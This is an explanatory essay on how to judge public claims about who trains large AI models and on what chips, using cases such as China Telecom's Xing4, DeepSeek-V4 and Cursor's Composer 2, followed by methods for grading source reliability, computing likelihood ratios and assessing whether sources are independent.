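# Judging public evidence about who is training large AI models

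## What it means to say that someone is training a large AI model

A large AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by running data through the model. Training the biggest models takes thousands of specialised chips and usually weeks or months. Companies do most of this work, mainly in the United States and China, and many of them publish less about it than they used to. Outsiders piece together who is training what from technical papers, executives' remarks, company filings, building permits, satellite images, leaks, press reports and the finished models themselves.

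The public often learns about a training run from a single sentence, such as the headline *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*, by Faisal (2026), on the technology site Paktechstan. That headline combines claims about who designed the training run, who operated it, who owned the chips, who rented them, where and when the run took place, how much computing it used, and whether the model started from scratch or from somebody else's. Good evidence for one of these claims can leave all the others unresolved.

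### The vocabulary

The "285B" in the headline stands for 285 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The effort of training a model depends on its size, measured in parameters, and on how much data it processes, measured in tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens.

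China Telecom's and DeepSeek's models are both mixture-of-experts models. Most of the parameters in such a model sit in separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. China Telecom's model has 256 experts and uses eight per token, plus one that processes every token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. China Telecom's model has 17 billion active parameters out of 285 billion, and DeepSeek's has 49 billion out of 1.6 trillion. Training compute tracks the number of active parameters much more closely than the total. DeepSeek's model has 5.6 times as many total parameters as China Telecom's, but only 2.9 times as many active ones.

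The first stage of training, pre-training, usually takes the most compute. In it, the model learns to predict the next token in a dataset of trillions of tokens. Post-training covers everything that adapts the model afterwards, such as fine-tuning on worked examples, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference and is not part of training, though it can use the same chips.

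A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run. By a common rule of thumb (about six FLOP per active parameter per token), the pre-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro took roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend, are processors that perform many of these operations at once. Because the chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI, does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal about 2.3 million H100e. The peak rates come from specification sheets, and real training runs reach only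 a fraction of them.

### The parts of the headline

The party "training" a large AI model can be any of four parties. The developer designs the model and the training run. The operator keeps the run going on the machines. The owner owns the chips, and the user has access to them, either by owning or renting them. One company can fill all four roles, but often they are split among several.

China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab describes the model series in a technical report, *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026). The report's abstract gives some of the details missing from the headline, but not all of them.

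| Part of the claim | Headline | Abstract of the technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | China Telecom | China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab |
| Operator | No name | No name, though the lab writes of "our pretraining infrastructure" |
| Owner of the chips | No name | No name, only "a large-scale production cluster" |
| Tenant, if any | No name | No name |
| Place and dates | None | None |
| Amount of compute | None | 8,192 chips, without a running time or a FLOP count |
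| Stages on Huawei chips | All | Pre-training |
| Starting point | Nothing | Nothing on whether the 285B model grew out of an older one |

The two texts differ in the second-last row. The lab reserves the phrase "trained entirely" for a smaller model of 29 billion parameters, but says only that it pre-trained the 285-billion-parameter model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Faisal's article is about Xing4.1-Preview, which matches the lab's larger design in size, layer count and number of experts. China Telecom may have made the broader claim at the release, or the wording may have become broader by the time it reached the headline. The lab probably used Ascend chips for the later stages too, given how much of its work concerns that platform, but that inference from the lab's habits is weaker evidence than a statement about this run.

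### Owners, users and operators

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest American developers, rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.19 million H100 equivalents (H100e) for Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 842,000 to 1.717 million. A companion Epoch dataset sorts chips by owner, so it counts nearly all of that capacity under the companies Anthropic rents from, mainly Amazon and Google. Both counts can be right, because one measures use and the other ownership. A reader who took the ownership figures as a ranking of AI developers would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had almost no compute.

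The technology company whose name is on a data centre may own it jointly with outside investors or the builder. Microsoft also rents some capacity from smaller cloud firms and then rents that capacity out again.

For some years Elon Musk's xAI was the exception, the one major stand-alone developer that owned most of the computing hardware it used. Then SpaceX acquired xAI, and in May 2026 SpaceX leased all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to a competitor, Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX data center deal* puts the site at more than 220,000 Nvidia processors and 300 megawatts. Musk said that his company had moved its own training to a second site, Colossus 2. Anthropic announced higher usage limits for its paying customers on the same day, which suggests that it wanted the chips at least partly for inference. One of the best-known AI training sites in the world thus had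 a new user, and perhaps a new purpose, under the same owner and at the same address, and a photograph of the building would hardly have shown the change.

Even a developer's total compute is a poor guide to what it is training. Epoch estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute capacity about evenly between inference and R&D. It had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models.

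It can also be hard to identify a single operator or location for a training run. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the American programming-software company Cursor, describes a run that used GPUs in three regions and ordinary processors in four. During reinforcement learning, a model has to produce many attempts at each task, and a separate company, Fireworks AI, ran that part on clusters in the United States and Europe. After every training step, Cursor uploaded the model's updated weights (the current values of its parameters) to shared cloud storage, and Fireworks' clusters downloaded them from there.

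### "Trained on Huawei chips"

American export controls limit which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy, so training on Huawei's chips gets a lot of press coverage. The phrase "training on Huawei's chips" can refer to several different events.

In the widest sense, training a model means carrying out every stage of its training. The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), by China Telecom's AI institute and Huawei, describes an earlier series of models as "trained end-to-end" on Ascend chips. More details are public for this claim than for most. RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* (2026) gives the place (Lingang, in Shanghai), the chip type (the Ascend 910B), the amount of training data (15 trillion tokens), and the size of the flagship model (105 billion parameters, of which 4.7 billion are active). Huawei makes the Ascend chips, so as a joint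 author of the training report it is reporting on its own product.

At other times the phrase means post-training alone, by someone other than the model's developer. In June 2026, Feng reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that researchers had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend chips. Feng's source was a social media post in which the Shenzhen government credited Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and two other research bodies. James described Huawei as the leader of the work in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (2026). The title page of *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a July paper on what appears to be the same work, carries only the institute's name.

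DeepSeek is not on any of these lists. The institute fine-tuned DeepSeek's released weights on 10,000 examples to specialise them for operations research, the mathematics of scheduling, transport and resource allocation. Summarising this as "DeepSeek trained its model on Huawei chips" gets both the developer and the training stage wrong. The work also provides no evidence about which chips DeepSeek used for its own pre-training on 33 trillion tokens.

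The names of the stages also vary somewhat between developers. The Shenzhen team counts "continued pre-training", a further round of next-token prediction on specialist text, as part of post-training, while Cursor treats the same kind of step as a separate phase before reinforcement learning. It is safer to go by what the developer did than by the label it used.

Sometimes the phrase is accurate but refers to a different model from the one a reader has in mind. In January 2026, ZDNet Korea's *"엔비디아 없어도 된다"…中 지푸AI, 화웨이 칩만으로 '두뇌' 만들었다* reported that the Chinese company Zhipu had made a "brain" (translated from Korean) using only Huawei chips. The report was about GLM-Image, an image generator, and not the language models for which Zhipu is better known.

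Shen (2026) wrote in June, in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, that Chinese chips were widely used for inference, but that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on them. Given these distinctions, this need not contradict the release of TeleChat3 months earlier, because Shen's claim covers only "top" models. If TeleChat3's flagship was trained on all 15 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb above gives it about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, less than a twentieth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure.

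### From scratch, or on top of another model

Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, a model of about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Users noticed references to Kimi and pressed the company. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, Cursor's Lee Robinson then said that about a quarter of the compute used for the final model had gone into the base model, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Moonshot confirmed in a public statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor had access to Kimi through Fireworks under a commercial licence.

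"Cursor trained Composer 2" is therefore a fair description of who designed the product and, by Robinson's figure, who did most of the computing, but it is a badly incomplete account of where the model came from. Even the best evidence about Cursor's chips could not have revealed Moonshot's part.

### Who needs which part

Regulators who set compute thresholds need to know the total FLOP and who the developer is. Epoch AI notes that some regulatory frameworks use a threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which DeepSeek-V4-Pro exceeds about a hundredfold. For a model like Composer 2, regulators also have to decide whose compute counts. Export-control officials care more about the type of chip, who owns it, who rents it and where it is, because a Chinese company can rent chips abroad that it could not import.

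Forecasters need to know both who owns compute and who uses it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* models the distribution of the world's AI compute separately by owner and by user. Researchers who study how performance grows with compute need to know how much compute a developer used and what model it started from. Otherwise, they will attribute results to Cursor's training that come partly from Moonshot's.

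### The kinds of public source

Their authors differ in what they are placed to see.

- Technical reports: the developer's staff saw the run itself, and they choose which details to print.
- Executives' posts and interviews: the speaker knows the company's contracts and plans, and may know the engineering only at second hand.
- Financial filings: a company sees its own purchases, leases and large customers, sometimes without naming them.
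- Permits: an authority sees what a builder has asked to install, such as generators, and not what the chips will do.
- Satellite and aerial images: anyone can see buildings, cooling equipment and the pace of construction.
- Leaks: a genuine internal document gives direct access to what its writer told colleagues or investors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) takes its figure for Anthropic's power capacity from a leaked memo by OpenAI, a rival.
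- Press reports: the reporter sees documents and hears people, and only occasionally sees a site.
- Analysts' estimates: the analyst sees parts of the supply chain, such as orders, prices and shipments, and infers the rest.
- Trackers, the public databases of models, chips or data centres: the compilers mostly see other sources on this list. Epoch marks its model records as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30.
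- Released weights: anyone with the files can measure a model's size and architecture and look for traces of an ancestor, but the files do not identify the owner of the chips.

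## Reliability of the source and credibility of the claim

A source that is well placed to see a training run can still be wrong about it or have a reason to mislead. Intelligence services have the same problem with informants, so they assess the reliability of the source separately from the credibility of the claim. Reliability is how much trust a source deserves in general, given its access, competence and interests. Credibility is how likely a particular claim is to be true, given everything else known about it.

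A reliable source can pass on a false claim, as when a careful reporter accurately quotes a company spokesman who is mistaken about which chips the engineers used. An unreliable source can also be right, since an anonymous account with a history of hoaxes may post a genuine internal document. According to The OSINTion's *Source Reliability Is Not a Property of the Source*, a newsletter article on investigating with public sources, a reliable source without direct access will be sincere but wrong, while a source with access and a strong motive to deceive can tailor its information to mislead.

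### The Admiralty code

British naval intelligence devised the best-known grading scheme around the time of the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. The scheme gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. The definitions below paraphrase a NATO standard of January 2003, which Valentina Dragos copied into a post on a university forum.

| Source | Label | Meaning |
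|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | Tried and trusted |
| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, with some doubt left in a particular case |
| C | Fairly reliable | Used occasionally in the past, and deserving some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | Wrong more often than right in the past |
| E | Unreliable | Past use has shown that it deserves no confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | No past use |

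| Information | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Certainly comes from a different source than the existing information |
| 2 | Probably true | Independence is uncertain, but earlier reports make the claim likely enough |
| 3 | Possibly true | Too little confirmation for a 2, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 4 | Doubtful | Tends to conflict with earlier reports or known behaviour |
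| 5 | Improbable | Flatly contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | No known behaviour to compare it with |

The standard requires raters to consider the two scales independently. A usually reliable source gets a B2 for a probably true claim and a B6 for a claim whose truth nobody can judge. F and 6 mean that the rater has no basis for a judgment, so they are not the lowest ratings on their scales.

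Suppose a made-up company, Larkmoor, releases a model, and four reports then appear about how many chips it used for pre-training. A rater might grade them as follows, in order of appearance.

| Report | Claim | Grade | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkmoor's technical report | 20,000 H100 chips | B3 | Its earlier reports held up where outsiders could check them. The figure fits its known purchases, but nobody else has reported it. |
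| A post by its chief executive | "More than 50,000" chips | C4 | He has posted only a few such figures before, mostly correct. This one conflicts with the technical report. |
| An anonymous leak | 20,000 H100 chips | F2 | The account is new. The leaker may have copied the figure, which rules out a 1, but the technical report makes it likely. |
| A news aggregator | 20,000 H100 chips | B2 | The site has usually been right. It may also have copied the figure. |

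These grades apply only to one claim about one run. A statement in the same technical report about where Larkmoor got its training data would need its own number, and perhaps its own letter. The chief executive might deserve a B on contracts he signed and a C on engineering.

The aggregator's grade is the oddest of the four. The site has a good record because it usually copies from good sources, but it has no first-hand knowledge of what happens in data centres. Its B2 is nominally better than the technical report's B3, even though only the report's writers had seen the run. The code defines A to E entirely by past performance, so a rater who follows the definitions literally can give a high letter to someone who had no way of knowing whether the claim was true.

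Grades 3, 4 and 5 depend on how well a claim fits what people already believe, so a true but surprising claim starts with a bad grade. Before SpaceX leased all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a leak about the deal would probably have earned a 4 or a 5, because it would have conflicted with years of reporting that xAI bought its chips to train its own models.

### How people use the grades

*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a US Army field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace studied in 1968. Fewer than half of its reports carried ratings. Of those that did, 87% had a letter and a number of the same rank (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and B2 alone made up 74%.

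Raters may have chosen the number to match the letter, or reliable sources may have sent in claims that were more likely to be true; the exercise can't distinguish between the two. Either way, a code with 36 possible grades carries little information when three-quarters of the reports get the same one. Irwin and Mandel suggested in 2019 that raters like B2 because it marks a report as useful and its source as trustworthy without sounding overconfident.

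In a follow-up, Baker and Mace compared the ratings of officers on an intelligence course with the answers their school considered correct. The officers' ratings differed from the school's about one time in seven for the source and 49% of the time for the information. A flow diagram that broke the rating into simple steps did not help.

Samet then tested how readers interpreted the grades. Thirty-seven Army captains near the end of a military intelligence course did the same tasks twice, two weeks apart. He excluded another 12 officers for incoherent answers, so his results probably overstate slightly how well the code works.

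In one task, the captains imagined that the enemy was about to attack one of two camps. They had a report for each camp, one with the better source grade and the other with the better information grade, such as A3 against C1. They sided with the report that had the better information grade 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

Another task tested whether the captains treated the two scales as independent. They were told that a computer fault had erased one of a report's two ratings, and they had to estimate the chances of each possible value from the rating that remained. Ten of the 37 answered as the Army's manual implied they should, treating the remaining rating as no evidence about the missing one. The other 27 expected the two to match. When Samet asked them directly, 24 of the 37 said that they could not really make the two judgements independently.

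The captains also turned grades into probabilities. On average, they gave an event reported under A1 a 96% chance of happening, against 81% for B2 and 14% for E5. A drop of two grades in the source had about the same effect as a drop of one in the information. But individual captains took "fairly reliable" to mean anything from 40% to 80% when they saw the label on its own, and they varied as much on "possibly true". They agreed much better on the order of the combined grades, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 between pairs of captains (1 would be perfect agreement). Two readers would thus both rank a C3 claim about a training run below a B2, but one reader might think the C3 claim twice as likely to be true as the other did.

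Samet defended the captains who merged the scales, arguing that when a reader knows only who sent a report, the source's past record is the best estimate of its accuracy. That seems right, but it undermines the two-character code, because a number derived from the letter looks to the next reader like a second judgement.

More recent experiments only partly support Samet's finding that the information grade dominates. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Participants answered questions about pairs of grades on a scale from 0 to 100. The analysts thought E1 information was slightly more likely to be accurate than A5 information, which agrees with Samet. They showed no clear preference when the conflict was less extreme,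 such as A3 against C1, and the public showed no clear preference for any of the three conflicting pairs.

The wording of the question affected the answers. When Kelly and colleagues asked how trustworthy the information was, instead of how likely it was to be accurate, the analysts favoured the better source in all three comparisons, and the public did so in two. A reader who asks whether a leak is "trustworthy" may therefore judge the leaker, so it is better to ask how likely the claim is to be true.

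These studies used invented camps and reports, so they could measure how people interpret grades but not whether the grades were right. There is good evidence that people merge the scales and disagree about what they mean, but much weaker evidence about how often merging them leads to false conclusions.

### From grades to a likelihood ratio

Samet's solution was to give each report a single number for how likely it is to be true, based on everything available, including the source's record. He would still have kept that record, perhaps with separate entries for different kinds of information. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) presents a more formal scheme that makes credibility the main rating and then updates it based on the source's reliability.

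Probability theory offers a simple way to do that updating. The reader multiplies the odds on the claim before the report arrived by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

If a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly nine times in ten, whatever the true answer is, its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. The same source can still leave two claims with very different probabilities, depending on how likely each was beforehand. A "yes" raises a claim with a 50% chance to 90%, but it raises a claim with a 1% chance to only about 8%, because the odds go from 1:99 to 9:99.

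For a single source, the ratio depends on three questions.

1. Could the source know? This covers access (was it in a position to see the fact?) and competence (would it have understood what it saw?).
2. Would it say so if it were false? Lies count here, and so do honest mistakes.
3. Would it say so if it were true? Many people who know the truth have reasons to keep quiet.

Let *k* be the probability that the source knows, *t* the probability that a knowing source makes the statement if it is true, and *f* the probability that a knowing source makes it if it is false. A source that does not know might make the statement anyway, with probability *g*, which is the same whether the statement is true or false. Then:

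likelihood ratio = (*k* × *t* + (1 − *k*) × *g*) / (*k* × *f* + (1 − *k*) × *g*)

If *k* is zero, the ratio is exactly 1, however honest the source is. The aggregator's B2 rating therefore adds no weight to its article. The site has no knowledge of its own, so any weight the article has comes from whatever it copied.

### A statement against interest

Suppose Larkmoor's head of engineering comments on whether the company trained its model from scratch or built it on another company's. Before any comment, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that Larkmoor used another company's model. The table works through two statements the engineer might make and one an anonymous account might post. All the inputs are invented.

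| Statement | *k* | *t* | *f* | *g* | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer: "We built it on another company's model" | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 54 | from 20% to 93% |
| Engineer: "We trained it from scratch" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.9 | from 80% to 89% |
| Anonymous account: "They built it on another company's model" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 2.4 | from 20% to 37% |

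For the first row, the top of the fraction is 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.2855. The bottom is 0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.00525. Their ratio is about 54, so the starting odds of 1:4 become about 13.6:1, a probability of 93%.

The engineer has the same access, competence and past record in the first two rows, and would get the same letter in the Admiralty code. Yet the first statement is strong evidence and the second is weak. Credit for the model is valuable to Larkmoor, so the engineer has little reason to give it away falsely and an obvious reason to claim it falsely. The first remark is a statement against interest, meaning one that disadvantages the speaker if people believe it.

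Such statements are rare, but that does not make them weaker evidence. In the example, the engineer would admit to using another company's model only 30% of the time when it was true. The admission is still strong evidence because the engineer would make it far less often if it were false.

The main problem with the anonymous account is that the poster may not have inside knowledge. Most accounts of this kind belong to people who don't, so even if real insiders never posted anything false (*f* = 0), the ratio would rise only from 2.4 to 2.5. A reader would learn more from checking whether the poster works at Larkmoor than whether the poster is honest.

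Deciding whether a claim is against interest takes some care. A company that reports using surprisingly few chips may look modest, but it is also advertising its efficiency. One sentence can contain both a concession and a favourable claim. Lee Robinson's statement about Composer 2 conceded that Cursor had started from somebody else's model, but it also credited Cursor with three-quarters of the compute. Users had already spotted the link to Kimi, so a denial would have been damaging, and the concession was less surprising than an unprompted one. The three-quarters figure deserves more scepticism because it favours Cursor.

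### Are invented numbers worse than none?

Nobody has counted how often heads of engineering falsely credit another company with their work, so the 0.005 in the table is a guess. A reader who sees only the final "93%" may take it for a measurement. Analysts have long been uneasy about putting numbers on such judgements. Kent (1964) argued in *Words of Estimative Probability* for more precision in intelligence judgements. One of his examples was a briefing officer who gave the length of a runway in feet and then called the site "almost certainly" a military airfield. According to the introduction to the archived essay, Kent's efforts to quantify what were essentially qualitative judgements did not prevail.

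Words carry the same uncertainty as numbers and make it harder to see, though the objection is right that the arithmetic adds no knowledge. Dhami (2018) summarises research showing that different people use the same phrase for different degrees of uncertainty, that each person's understanding of a phrase is fuzzy, and that context can shift that understanding. Samet's captains, who gave 40% to 80% for "fairly reliable", had been trained on the official labels they were using.

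With numbers, a reader can also check which guesses matter. If the engineer were four times as likely to make the admission falsely (*f* = 0.02), the likelihood ratio would fall from 54 to 15, and the final probability would be 79% instead of 93%. If *f* were 0.001, the ratio would be about 197 and the probability 98%. For the boast, any *f* between 0.20 and 0.70 gives a final probability between 82% and 94%, from a start of 80%. The precise figures matter less than the pattern, which is that the admission raises the probability far more than the boast does under all of these assumptions. The starting probability matters too. At the original ratio of 54, a reader who began at 5% instead of 20% would end at 74% after the admission.

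Letter grades may be enough for someone who only needs to decide which of four reports to read first, because the captains agreed well on their order. Numbers are more useful when a reader has to say how much a report should change an estimate.

Raters' probabilities would deserve more trust if people checked them against the facts. About 70% of the claims that a rater gives a 70% chance should turn out to be true. Samet expected "formidable problems" in getting raters to that standard, and hoped that training with feedback would help. Feedback on claims about training runs is slow to come, because companies often never release the facts that would settle them. Until someone has kept a record of how often raters are right, a likelihood ratio of 54 means little more than "somewhere between 15 and 200".

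## When two sources count as independent

A reader with several reports on the same claim can multiply their likelihood ratios together, but only if the sources are independent.

Suppose a reader again gives a 20% chance to the claim that Larkmoor built its model on another company's, and five news sites then report that it did. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the sites are independent, the reader multiplies the starting odds of 1:4 by 4 five times, or by 1,024 in total. The new odds are 256:1, a probability of about 99.6%. If four of the sites copied the fifth, which the articles themselves may not show, the reader multiplies by 4 only once and gets even odds, a probability of 50%.

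### Why good sources agree

Independent sources often agree because they are describing the same facts. Suppose two reporters each have their own contact inside Larkmoor. Each reports "yes" 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, which gives the ratio of 4. The chance that the second reporter will say yes is 32% before either publishes, and it rises to 50% once the first has said yes, because the claim now looks more likely.

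The two reports are therefore related, but only through the truth of the claim. Someone who already knew the truth would put the second reporter's chance of a "yes" at 80% or 20%, whatever the first had written. This is what independence means here, and it takes two equations, in which the vertical bar stands for "given that":

P(both say yes | true) = P(A says yes | true) × P(B says yes | true)

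P(both say yes | false) = P(A says yes | false) × P(B says yes | false)

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, credits Richard Jeffrey with the point that only this conditional kind of independence matters. Sources that are even slightly reliable will not be independent in the simpler sense, because one source's report changes the probability of the other's.

Both equations are necessary. Heckerman (2013), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, found that an early medical program's method of combining evidence assumed independence both when a hypothesis was true and when it was false. The equation for false claims is easier to forget and usually does more damage when it doesn't hold. Two reporters who each make a mistake 20% of the time will both be wrong 4% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% of the time if they always make the same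 mistakes.

The equation can fail even when nobody has copied anybody, because a claim may be false in more than one way. Suppose the claim is that Larkmoor trained its model on Nvidia's H100 chips. If the claim is false, Larkmoor is equally likely to have used Nvidia's similar H200 chips or Google's TPUs. Two reporters each say "H100" 80% of the time if that is right, 40% of the time if the chips were H200s, and never if they were TPUs. Each report on its own has a ratio of 4. If the claim is false, the chance that both reporters say "H100" is 8%, rather than the 4% that independence would give, so the two reports together have a ratio of 8 rather than 16. Both reporters are prone to the same error because an H200 is easy to mistake for an H100.

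Glymour (1985) discussed the same pair of equations, used in PROSPECTOR, a mineral exploration program. He agreed with its critics that the equations were too strong when applied to every hypothesis in a set of rivals. A reader can avoid the problem by comparing the claim with each alternative separately, here the H200 and then the TPU, instead of with the general possibility that the claim is false.

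### Five articles and one telephone call

The standard example of lost independence comes from Henrion (1986), *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems*. A listener hears on the radio that the Chernobyl accident may already have killed several thousand people, and gives the report little credence. Other radio and television stations and newspapers then carry similar reports, and the listener comes to believe it. A couple of days later, the listener learns that all of them relied on one wire-service report, which relied on a single unconfirmed telephone interview from Moscow, and becomes much less confident. Henrion thought most people could reason this way without special vocabulary, but the best-known computer systems of the time could not.

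*Process, Structure, and Modularity in Reasoning with Uncertainty* (D'Ambrosio, 2013) gives a numerical version of the story. One radio report gives a 70% probability that thousands have died. A newspaper report raises this to 91% if the program treats the two reports as independent, but the figure returns to 70% once the program accounts for their shared source. The 91% figure treats each report as a separate 70% chance of establishing the claim, and is the chance that at least one does (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). Likelihood ratios give a smaller rise. If one report raises a reader's probability from 50% to 70%, a second independent report of the same strength raises it to about 84%.

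For the five articles about Larkmoor, what matters is the number of separate root sources behind them.

| Separate root sources | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability, from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 16 | 80% |
| 3 | 64 | 94% |
| 4 | 256 | 98.5% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 99.6% |

Some readers make the opposite mistake and count only the best source. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) criticises a rule from argumentation theory that makes a conclusion supported by independent witnesses only as strong as its single strongest support. Under that rule, thousands of further witnesses, each slightly less reliable than the best one, would add nothing.

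Often the reader does not know how many root sources there are. Splitting the difference between 50% and 99.6% then gives far too high an estimate. Suppose the five sites are either fully independent or all repeating one report, and that each separate report is a "yes" 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false.

| Chance that all five share one root | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability, from 20% |
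|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 | 99.6% |
| 1% | 143 | 97% |
| 10% | 18 | 82% |
| 50% | 5.6 | 58% |
| 100% | 4 | 50% |

Even a one-in-ten chance that five sites copied the same report removes most of the extra support their agreement would add. If each site has a one-in-five chance of reporting a false claim as true, five independent sites would all do so only about once in 3,000 times, while five copies of one report would do so one time in five. So if the claim is false and all five sites report it, they almost certainly copied. Tracing two of the articles to different origins is therefore more useful than finding a sixth article.

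### Four ways to lose independence

- **Copying.** A reporter takes the claim from another reporter's article.
- **A common root source.** Two reporters who have never read each other's work rely on the same press release or the same insider.
- **A shared assumption.** Analysts work separately but use the same questionable figure, such as the power each chip draws, to turn a data centre's electricity supply into a number of chips.
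- **A shared interest.** Two parties gain from the same statement. A chipmaker and a developer may both want the public to believe that the developer trained its model entirely on the chipmaker's products.

The reports may look alike in all four cases. Pilditch and colleagues therefore separate shared evidence, direct conferring and shared background, because you can't tell which is present from a high correlation between sources. They also cite experiments in which ordinary people failed to see how redundant reports become when sources share evidence, but seemed to judge the effect of shared backgrounds more accurately.

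One of their examples shows that a second report based on the same source still adds evidence, but less than one based on a different source. Two friends, Alex and Jessie, say that there will be a storm tomorrow. The weather forecasts they rely on are right 80% of the time, and the published figures imply that each friend also passes a forecast on correctly 80% of the time. Alex's statement raises the probability of a storm from 50% to 68%. Jessie's statement raises it further, to 82% if she saw a different forecast and to 76% if she saw the same one.

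Jessie's statement is still useful when Jessie and Alex read the same forecast, because Alex might have misread it. But if a hundred more friends passed on that forecast, the probability would only approach 80%, the accuracy of the forecast itself. Similarly, when twenty reporters quote a Larkmoor press release, we can be very confident that Larkmoor made the statement, but no more confident that it's true.

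Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) develop this idea for voting. The classic jury theorem holds that if voters are independent and each is more likely right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann object that voters' opinions have common causes, such as evidence they all saw, so holding the truth fixed is not enough to make their votes independent. The common causes must be held fixed too. The reliability of even a huge majority is therefore limited by the evidence its members share.

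The calculation gets harder when the reader sees only a summary. Pilditch and colleagues add a third friend, Danny, who hears from Alex and Jessie and passes on his own verdict. He says yes 70% of the time if both of them did, 50% if they disagreed, and 30% if both said no. His "yes" raises the probability of a storm to 57%, whether Alex and Jessie saw one forecast or two. Pilditch and colleagues attribute this to having given Danny the same table of probabilities in both cases, which seems too strong. If Danny said yes only when both the others had, his "yes" would raise the probability to 82% with separate forecasts and 76% with a shared one. They are still right that a reader has to know how Danny combines what he hears, and that the model cannot supply this. Readers of a news summary or a tracker that prints one figure from several sources are in the same position.

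Shared interests cause a subtler problem, because two parties can make the same false claim without any contact. Suppose a developer and its chip supplier each announce that the developer trained a model on the supplier's chips. If the claim were true, each would announce it 80% of the time. If it were false, there is a 20% chance that both are under strong pressure to boast, and each would then still announce it 80% of the time. Without that pressure, each would announce it only 5% of the time. One announcement alone has a likelihood ratio of 4. The two together have a ratio of about 4.9, not 16, because if the claim is false, one announcement makes it more likely that both parties are under pressure, and so that the other will announce it too.

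If the reader learns that the pressure is strong, the two announcements become independent again, but each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is worthless as evidence. A bias therefore makes the sources dependent when the reader only suspects it, and weakens each one separately when the reader knows about it.

Goldman thinks that a bias across a whole field is harder for outsiders to spot than one person's financial interest. He illustrates financial interest with a study of research reports on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap might also arise partly because companies choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs. Either way, five favourable reports funded by drug companies would be much weaker evidence than five from unconnected sponsors.

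### What a follower adds

Goldman asks whether a non-expert should side with the larger group when experts disagree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour that passes through many people who have no access to the facts. The number of believers doesn't seem to matter in either case. His formal argument for this follows, where X is the person already heard and Y is someone who agrees.

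1. If the evidence is that X believes the claim, a reader should revise the odds by the likelihood ratio of X's belief.
2. If the evidence is that X and Y both believe it, the reader should use the likelihood ratio of their joint belief.
3. By the rules of probability, the ratio for both equals the ratio for X alone, multiplied by P(Y believes | X believes, true) / P(Y believes | X believes, false).
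4. A blind follower believes everything X believes, true or false. Both probabilities in that last fraction are 1, so the fraction is 1.
5. The fraction is also 1 if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the percentage is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".
6. Y's agreement therefore adds nothing to X's.

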